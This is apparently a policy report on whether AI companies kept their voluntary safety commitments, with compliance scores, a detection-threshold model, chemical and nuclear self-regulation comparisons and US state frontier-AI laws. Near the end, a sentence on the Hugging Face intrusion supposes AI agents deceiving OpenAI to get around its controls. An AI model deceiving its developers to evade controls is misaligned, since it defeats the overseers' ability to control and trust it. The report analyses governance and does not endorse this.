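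Companies also scored poorly on some of the promises most relevant to governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. They were also the only two with evidence of red-teaming for every type of risk named in the commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

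### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. The difference is clear in red-teaming, where the first seven companies earned 57% of the available points and the other nine earned 19%.

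Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, predicts the scores even better. The six companies that were members at the end of 2024 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Inflection AI, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. But Inflection was not a typical early signatory, because most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

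Forum membership also earned companies points directly. Amazon's membership, for example, earned it one point for sharing information with other companies and another for joining a body that shares information about risks. Two points out of 30 equal about 7 percentage points, so they explain at most a fifth of the gap. The members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to test models and write reports, and the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of membership.

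### What a low score can mean

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the scoring counts undisclosed compliance as failure. Only the commitment on public reporting, which accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, required companies to publish anything. A company that satisfied 24 indicators but published evidence for only 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that satisfied only 15 and published evidence for all of them. This scoring rule affects weight security most, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help someone steal the weights.

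Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons for silence but argue that most could reveal more without harming themselves. At least one company had earned each of the three points on weight security, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

The scores can also be too generous. The researchers read what companies published but did not inspect the companies, so a false statement could earn a point. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

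Companies' own claims of compliance are even less reliable. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this as public reporting, not information sharing. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems.

The commitments covered only some models, so a company that did nothing might not have broken them. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, and the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under a strict reading, a company that never released such a model had few duties. The researchers still scored every company on its flagship model at the end of 2024.

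The average also gives equal weight to commitments that differ in importance. Publishing a list of suitable uses for a model earns one point, and so does giving a government non-public information about the model's dangers. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risks would learn more from the scores for red-teaming and information sharing than from the total.

### Did signing change anything?

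Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and scored them only once, so their results can't show how much signing changed the companies' behavior. A company can score well by promising what it already does. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would also need to know how the companies behaved before they signed and how similar companies behaved without signing. Suppose signatories had scored 40% in early 2023 and 53% at the end of 2024, while similar companies that did not sign had risen from 40% to 50%. Signing would then explain about 3 of the 13 percentage points, and the other 10 would have happened anyway.

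Apple's score of 13% is a weak baseline for how OpenAI or Google would have behaved without the commitments. Apple had signed only five months before the scoring ended, but it sells AI mainly as a feature of its devices and had released few models. A better comparison would apply the same rubric to developers that never made the 2023 commitments, such as xAI and the French company Mistral. No later study seems to have done this, or to have scored the original signatories again in 2026.

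### Testing after Bletchley

Developers were slow to give the British government the access they had accepted in principle at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had not yet let UK AISI test their models before release. Google DeepMind had come closest, by allowing tests of its most capable Gemini models before their full release. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that the company was working with the institute but that testing before release was difficult to put into practice.

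The Bletchley statement set no date for access, so none of the three developers had missed a deadline. But Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 without the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge as the British government had presented it.

Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. By the end of 2025, UK AISI said it had evaluated more than 30 advanced models.

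That total shows that the institute had become a regular tester, but not how often developers gave it models before release or how long it had to test them. According to the joint reports of 2024, the testers had limited time. A test that begins a few days before a launch can find an obvious danger, but it leaves the developer little time to correct it. Developers therefore began to keep the Bletchley pledge late, and to a standard they largely set themselves.

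### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they included a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The table, based on METR's lists of published frameworks, shows what the sixteen original signatories had done by then.

| Position when the summit opened | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
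| Published between the two summits | Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Published a draft | xAI |
| No framework on METR's lists | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the sixteen companies kept the promise on time, or ten if a draft counts. Four more companies later joined the commitments, and two of them, Nvidia and the coding company Magic, also published frameworks. At the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies out of twenty that had published one.

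xAI's draft barely met the requirement. It applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. That would have been in May 2025, but the company did not publish its final framework until August.

The publication dates are better evidence than the 2023 scores that a promise can change behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written their frameworks, so the Seoul commitments required little new of them in this respect. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. Companies that had planned to publish anyway would probably have done so at different times over the year. The deadline clearly affected when they published, though the promise may only have brought forward documents that some of them were already writing.

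Publishing a framework is also the easiest of the companies' Seoul promises to keep. Following it when a model crosses a threshold is harder, and a company can rewrite its framework before that happens. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had been the first to publish a framework, dropped its pledge to pause.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, a dispute about Google showed how two sides can interpret the same promise differently. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and soon made it available to users of its free Gemini app. It waited until about three weeks after the release to publish a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. Critics thought the first version had too little detail to show whether Google had followed its own safety framework.

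In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in a letter that the campaign group PauseAI organised. They argued that safety information was of little use if it arrived after the public had started using the model.

Google first argued that the March release was experimental and said it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. After the letter, a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks by UK AISI and others.

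Google has the better argument on the wording. The Seoul text includes a commitment to public transparency, but it sets no date for a report on each model and allows companies to withhold some sensitive information. The critics are right about the purpose. Calling a release experimental does not make a model safer, and millions of people could use this one before they could read about its tests. The answer about UK AISI also omits whether the institute had finished testing before 25 March, which is the most important fact. If governments want reports before release, they need to include that deadline in the commitment.

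### Progress under the Accord

It is too early to judge whether the Accord's six signatories have kept to it, because none of its deadlines had arrived by 4 December 2026. The table shows each company's score on the 2023 commitments and any outside evaluation it was known to have arranged.

| Signatory | Score on 2023 commitments | Outside evaluation known by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
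| Anthropic | 80% | Access for METR, SecureBio and Faculty |
| Google | 77% | Took part in METR's trial of February and March 2026 |
| Meta | 67% | Took part in the same trial |
| Nvidia | 50% | None publicly known |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Did not sign | None publicly known |

OpenAI and Anthropic are furthest along, but the Accord may not be the reason, since both had already promised to admit evaluators when they signed it. METR's trial with Google and Meta also came before the Accord. It is unclear whether the current arrangements count as hiring an external auditor, because METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and each of OpenAI's four evaluators is examining only part of the company's work.

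Faisal reports that, besides the five main steps in the schedule, the companies must produce plans for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year. The government's task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum instead of individually. This could make the companies' progress easier to compare, but it puts an industry association between the government and the companies it wants to track.

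Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and let the public verify them. The December dates add precision. But the same duties apply to all six companies, even though Nvidia mainly sells chips and the others mainly develop models or products that use them. In 2024, by contrast, the White House tailored some of its commitments on sexual images to the platforms each company ran.

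Public verification has improved least. The researchers suggested that companies publish a report on every commitment six months after making it, which for the Accord would be the end of March 2027. The published schedule does not require companies to publish an audit. Someone scoring the Accord next year could easily find out whether Nvidia had an auditor, but might not be able to learn what the auditor found.

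### Do companies keep the promises that help them?

A sceptic might expect companies to keep a promise only when it also serves their business. The 2023 scores allow a rough test of this. The table pairs several indicators with a necessarily subjective estimate of the commercial benefit a company could expect.

| Promise | Likely benefit to the company | Companies with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Advertises the product | 16 of 16 |
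| Report unsuitable uses | Helps deflect blame for misuse | 15 of 16 |
| Report models' limitations | Mixed | 12 of 16 |
| Train students and workers | Creates future customers | 8 of 16 |
| Include AI in existing rewards for finding flaws | Finds faults cheaply | 7 of 16 |
| Report safety evaluations | Small, and may reveal weaknesses | 5 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | Small | 2 of 16 |
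| Help citizens understand AI | Small | 0 of 16 |

The strongest support comes from comparing promises within the same commitment. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported safety evaluations. A company that has already written a report on its model could add its safety results with little extra work. Some of the other 11 may have had no evaluations to report, which would be a more serious failure.

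Other results fit less well. Most companies reported their models' limitations, which hardly helps sales but may reduce complaints and lawsuits. Paying outsiders to find flaws usually costs much less than a successful attack, yet fewer than half of the companies showed evidence of including AI in their existing schemes for doing this.

The lowest score, for protecting model weights, is the clearest problem for the claim. Companies have a strong reason to guard their weights, because a rival with stolen weights could run a model that was very expensive to develop. Most companies probably do protect them to some extent and say little about it. The scores therefore support a narrower conclusion, that companies publish evidence when publishing helps them, and are a much poorer guide to what companies do in private.

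The later promises mostly fit the same pattern. The Seoul frameworks were easy to publish, and most of the large developers met the deadline. Giving government testers access could delay a launch, and developers were late to provide it. But OpenAI and Anthropic continued to provide access after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, although they also benefited from the technical help the tests gave them.

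A promise that is expensive to keep and easy for outsiders to check would be a better test. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but hiring one is cheap for companies of this size. Delaying a profitable model because the auditor found a serious fault would be expensive, but the Accord does not clearly require it.

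## What keeps an agreement alive when no court enforces it?

No court enforces the Accord as a contract, so the companies need another reason to keep it once a promise becomes burdensome. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Because the gain usually comes immediately and the loss later, such agreements last only if the parties care enough about the future and expect others to notice cheating.

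### How much detection a promise needs

In this invented example, a developer has promised to hold back any model that fails its safety tests. It earns 10 each period it keeps the promise. If it secretly releases failing models, it earns 16 a period until somebody finds out, and 4 a period from then on, because customers leave and rivals stop holding back their own failing models. Each period counts 0.8 times as much to the developer as the one before.

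Keeping the promise for ever is worth 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. Earning 4 for ever is worth 20, so exposure costs the developer 30. A developer that cheats for one period gains 6 immediately and risks losing 30 in the next period, which counts as 24 today. If q is the chance of detection in each period, the developer does at least as well by keeping its promise when:

24q ≥ 6, or q ≥ 0.25

The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to go on cheating until somebody catches it. That plan is worth 16(1 + q)/(0.2 + 0.8q), which gives these values:

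| Chance of detection in each period | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 63 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 32 | 50 |

An auditor can reach the threshold without seeing everything. One who examines a third of a company's work each period, and catches three-quarters of the breaches in that third, has exactly a 0.25 chance of detecting a breach that is equally likely to be anywhere in the work.

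Verification also makes the developer's promise credible to rivals. If the chance of detection is 0.1, a rival that does the same calculation will expect the developer to cheat, whatever its chief executive says. If the developer lets in an evaluator who raises that chance to 0.5, the rival can believe the promise. In a Stag Hunt, that belief is enough to make the rival careful too.

The result depends heavily on how long the penalty lasts. If customers and rivals forgive the developer after two periods, the developer loses only 8.64 in today's terms from being exposed, and the required chance of detection rises to about 0.7. If they forgive it after one period, even certain detection is not enough.

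Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance in each period that some company will gain a decisive lead, after which the agreement will no longer matter. The next period then counts only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 as much as this one, and the chance of detection needed to make the developer keep its promise rises from 0.25 to 0.67. If the chance of a decisive lead is above about 38%, even certain detection will not be enough. A developer that hopes to gain the lead by cheating has even less reason to be patient.

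Part of the penalty in this example is that rivals stop being careful too. This hurts the cheater, but it also exposes the public to more unsafe models. A penalty that falls only on the cheater, such as lost customers or a higher insurance premium, would be much safer.

### Responsible Care: codes without inspectors

The US chemical industry operated for more than a decade under a code of conduct with little verification and almost no penalty for breaking it. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, found that trade associations impose them in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently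 unsafe.

In 1989 the US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, and required all its members to adopt it. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

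King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that 3,606 facilities had reported to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than expected for their size and products. A company with a poor record had more to gain from membership, because it made the company look like its cleaner competitors.

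After 1990, members of Responsible Care cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. The average annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at the total might have credited the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped most by drawing campaigners' attention to the companies outside it.

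They were cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this was a weak test. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members.

A larger study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of which companies chose to join. It followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. For each plant whose company owned several, it predicted membership from conditions at the company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join the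 programme, but it would not directly change pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of average progress. The earlier draft used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to the number of employees. It mostly found no difference, though some calculations showed increases of 7% to 9%. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular increase.

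The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership in the programme reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants each year, or 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. An explosion is immediately visible and damages the company's own plant, whereas extra pollution harms mainly the neighbours. By the reasoning in the example above, companies would put more effort into preventing explosions, though the study did not test this explanation.

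### What outside certification added

The association later responded to critics by requiring members to hire outside auditors, and certification became compulsory from 2005. If the main weakness had been a lack of verification, members should then have started to improve faster than other companies.

Two studies found no clear evidence that third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. Certification may still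 have had some effect, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of the studies.

The most likely explanation is the auditors' criteria, which required a company to have a system for managing safety and pollution but set no limit on emissions. A company with high emissions and well-organised paperwork could pass. In terms of the example, certification raised the chance of detecting a missing procedure much more than the chance of detecting excess pollution.

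The Accord's audit clause carries the same risk. An auditor can verify most of the Accord's text by confirming that a company has internal controls, an internal team and a board committee, without finding out whether the company's models are safe.

### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

Nuclear power is the standard example of self-regulation that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The best-known account, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every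 other licensee".

McCarthy meant that another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why this was plausible. A country can generate electricity in other ways, so it can do without nuclear power if the public loses confidence in the reactors. They add that government agencies regulated the plants' revenues, which limited how much an owner could gain by taking risks. In the example, such a limit would reduce the 16 that a cheater earns.

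INPO's inspectors include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, follow-up inspections, pressure from other companies and the effect on insurance rates. He also emphasises chief executives' involvement and INPO's exclusive focus on nuclear safety.

INPO's founders planned from the start to link it with insurance. *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, a Reason article from the time, calls this link the key to making INPO work. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. Jack Devanney, a critic of the nuclear regulator, argues that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

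The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could impose a further penalty. INPO has no legal authority over a plant, but the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can close one. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not routinely substitute reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, for its own inspections. However, about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's reports were confidential, so the public learned less than it otherwise would have.

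Confidentiality probably made utilities more candid, and it did less harm because insurers and other utilities' chief executives could act on INPO's judgements. A confidential report on an AI model is less useful if only the developer's staff read it.

The record since 1979 is good but hard to attribute to INPO alone. Taylor and Wolak note that no major accident had happened at an American plant since Three Mile Island, and that the plants' output rose from less than half of their capacity in the early 1970s to about 91% in 2010. But almost every utility joined INPO at the same time, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. The government also changed its own regulation after the accident.

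INPO missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's lid. David Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, points out that INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's. A plant that falls below the legal minimum has therefore already fallen below INPO's standards, and effective enforcement by INPO would have corrected the decline earlier.

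### Inspection and explicit threats

The contrast between chemicals and nuclear power suggests that self-regulation works better with a strong regulator behind it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied how that pressure works at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some facilities had committed to finding and reporting their own violations under a government policy that reduced the penalties for violations they disclosed.

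Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

The finding about threats complicates the bargaining model, in which a stronger threat produces a stricter agreement. A threat may persuade a company to sign, but a company that signs only to escape punishment may then do as little as it can. The study cannot entirely rule out the simpler explanation that companies willing to commit without a threat already took compliance more seriously. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

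The Accord meets one of these conditions. Trump had rejected new rules before the signing, so the companies faced little explicit threat from Washington. But no American regulator watches their development work as closely as the NRC watches reactors.

### Do the conditions exist in frontier AI?

The table compares the three industries on five conditions that help an agreement last. The figures for nuclear power come from World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

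| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | US nuclear power | Frontier AI under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | About 160, with many more companies outside | 26 utilities at 66 sites | Six signatories, with other large developers outside |
| Visible breaches | Public data on emissions, but no outside inspection of compliance | Regular inspections by peers and the government | Easy to see a missed deadline, hard to see a careless test |
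| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong, because one accident could close every plant | Partial |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs, possible closure | None stated |
| Regulator in reserve | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Could close a plant | Lawsuits over deception, but no US power to stop a model |

The small number of developers does the most to help an agreement last. Six companies can notice one another's behaviour more easily than 160 can, and each knows that its breach might end the agreement. But Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the Accord, whereas INPO covered its whole industry.

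Developers also share a reputation to some extent, since AI shares fell across the industry in September 2026, but they are less clearly hostages of one another than the utilities were. The Hugging Face intrusion led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, but no government closed other developers' laboratories in response. AI may be closer to banking. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks had less reason to restrain each other before the 2008 crisis because governments considered finance essential and would not close the whole industry after a failure. Governments that consider AI essential to economic or military strength would give developers similar protection.

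A shared reputation can also weaken the penalty for a breach. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. A company that cheats then bears only part of the damage. Its competitors have a reason to stop it, but they also need a way to do so. Utilities could send inspectors and threaten a plant's insurance. AI developers have no comparable power over one another, and antitrust law may limit how severely competitors can punish a member of an industry agreement.

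Insurers could supply the missing penalty without any new statute. If a developer needed a good outside evaluation to get affordable accident insurance, breaking its promises would immediately become expensive. But insurers still have few accidents to help them judge such evaluations. Large developers might also choose to bear their own losses, an option nuclear operators lack because the law requires them to carry insurance.

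The closest equivalent to the NRC is the European Commission, which can now order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It enforces the EU's AI Act, not the Accord, but evidence that a company ignored a dangerous fault could matter under both.

Some researchers think peer pressure can work with few formal penalties. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cited an analysis that attributed Responsible Care's success to informal pressure between executives. The pollution studies give little support to this view, although the accident study is more favourable. The commission concluded that industries can usefully police themselves only where government also has a strong presence.

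### Where the comparison fails

An INPO inspector can spend years learning how reactors fail, because reactor designs change slowly. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and its successor may have abilities that last year's tests did not cover. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes need a forum for negotiating new rules as conditions change. The Accord's regular meetings could become that forum, but they would have to produce new standards much faster than the chemical or nuclear industry did.

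AI developers also compete far more directly than utilities. A utility can lend an engineer to inspect another company's reactor without losing customers, but OpenAI could hardly let Google's researchers examine its training methods. World Nuclear News describes the same obstacle to copying INPO in the oil industry, where companies use more varied technology and guard their techniques. Evaluators such as METR avoid this problem because they sell no rival model, but they lack the experience of running a frontier laboratory.

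Experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety, so an evaluator may mistakenly accuse a careful developer of cheating. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this in each period of the example, and customers and rivals react as if the developer had cheated. Keeping the promise is then worth 45 instead of 50, because an honest developer may lose its reputation anyway. The chance of detecting real cheating must now be at least 0.35. More frequent tests would not solve the problem if they also produced more false accusations.

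All six signatories of the Accord are American, so foreign developers can take customers from them without breaking any promise. If this competition reduces the earnings of a developer that keeps its promise from 10 to 8, and a cheater still earns 16, the required chance of detection doubles to 0.5. A foreign company that released an unsafe model would also damage trust in the signatories, who could neither inspect nor penalise it. By contrast, American utilities had regulated revenues and mostly local customers, so they had little risk of losing business to a foreign reactor operator that skipped its inspections.

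## Do voluntary agreements lead to laws or delay them?

On one view, voluntary agreements are a trial run for legislation. Companies learn which safety practices are workable, legislators get wording that developers have already accepted, and a developer that pays for tests has a reason to want a law that binds its rivals too. On the opposing view, an agreement makes a law seem less urgent and lets the industry write the standard that any later law adopts.

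Wildeford sees some merit in both answers. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and those practices later became the foundation for federal aviation rules. He thinks showing that a practice works voluntarily is crucial to making it law, because a badly designed rule can backfire. But aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI models change greatly within two or three years. Industries have also tended to learn from disasters. A dam failure that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Wildeford fears that the worst AI accidents would leave no opportunity to learn from them.

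### From published frameworks to California's SB 53

The best example of a promise that became law is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently.

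The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year. The table compares these duties with what companies promised in 2023 and 2024.

| Earlier promise | Record before the law | Large developer's duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
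| Publish a safety framework | 9 of 16 companies on time | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Lowest score of the 2023 commitments | Describe the protection in the framework |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 of 16 companies | Publish a summary of risk assessments by the time of release |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
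| Explain any role for outside assessors | No promise to involve them | Explain how outsiders are used and report how far they took part |
| Withhold a model if its risks are too high | Each company judged for itself | No general ban |

SB 53 settles the kind of dispute that arose over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card. A developer must now publish its report before or when it makes a model available to others, unless it gives access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could hardly use that exception for a free app with millions of users, even if it called the release experimental.

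The strongest promise from Seoul, not to deploy a model that is too dangerous, did not become a general rule. It can still become binding on a particular company, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A company that promises in its framework to withhold a model under certain conditions must do so until it removes the promise. But it can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but the law could only make the company explain its decision, not keep the pledge.

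California also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This lets the state act on a broken promise more directly than it could under general consumer law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The duty to report accidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or damage above $1 billion. The Hugging Face intrusion had no known casualties. It would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

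### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, closely follows SB 53. An earlier version of the act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition was the closest any of these states came to writing the Seoul promise into law, but it was dropped in the final negotiations. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

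The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, and the bill became law that summer. It is the only one of the three states' laws that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law also regulates auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and requires publication of audit results.

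The Illinois law applies even to companies that never signed a voluntary agreement. It covers a developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in Illinois, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, although many of the main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Microsoft and Amazon could stay out of the Accord, but the law requires them to be audited if they meet these conditions.

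The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the higher figure is 0.6% of revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU's AI Act. The state may also publish a list of compliant developers, and a company with large business customers might care more about being on it than about the fines.

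A more serious limit is that the auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework, so they may find that a company has kept every promise in a weak one. Certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness. The Illinois law turns a voluntary practice into a duty but lets the developer decide how demanding the practice is. The law therefore supports both the hope that voluntary promises lead to laws and the worry that companies write the standard.

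The Illinois law may have encouraged the six companies to promise in the Accord that they would hire auditors. Illinois had already required audits when they made that promise in September 2026, and any signatory covered by the law would have needed an auditor eventually. The Accord brought the date forward from January 2028 to the end of December 2026.

### California's laws on auditors

California passed two laws on AI audits in 2026, and neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 instructs a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk. It expressly does not oblige any developer to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill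 to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies overseen by the attorney general would have certified models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this, along with a later plan for a state AI safety commission. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant in a lawsuit but does not settle it. A developer gets less protection for volunteering, but an injured person does not have to overcome a presumption based on an audit that may have been superficial.

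For the new standards, the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful because few people outside the companies know how frontier models work, but they will be advising on the criteria for choosing their employers' auditors. The agency makes the final decision and must consider whether an auditor is independent. Auditors may accept payment from the company they assess as long as the fee does not depend on the result, which is a weaker safeguard than the central fund tested in Gujarat.

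The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet standards of independence, and members of the public can report misconduct. Drafts of the bill would have taken effect two years earlier and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired later.

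| Law | Who must act | What becomes compulsory | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, especially those with revenue above $500 million | Published frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on terms close to California's | Published frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar duties, plus annual outside audits | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
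| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors that want its designation | Criteria for designating auditors | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 2028 |
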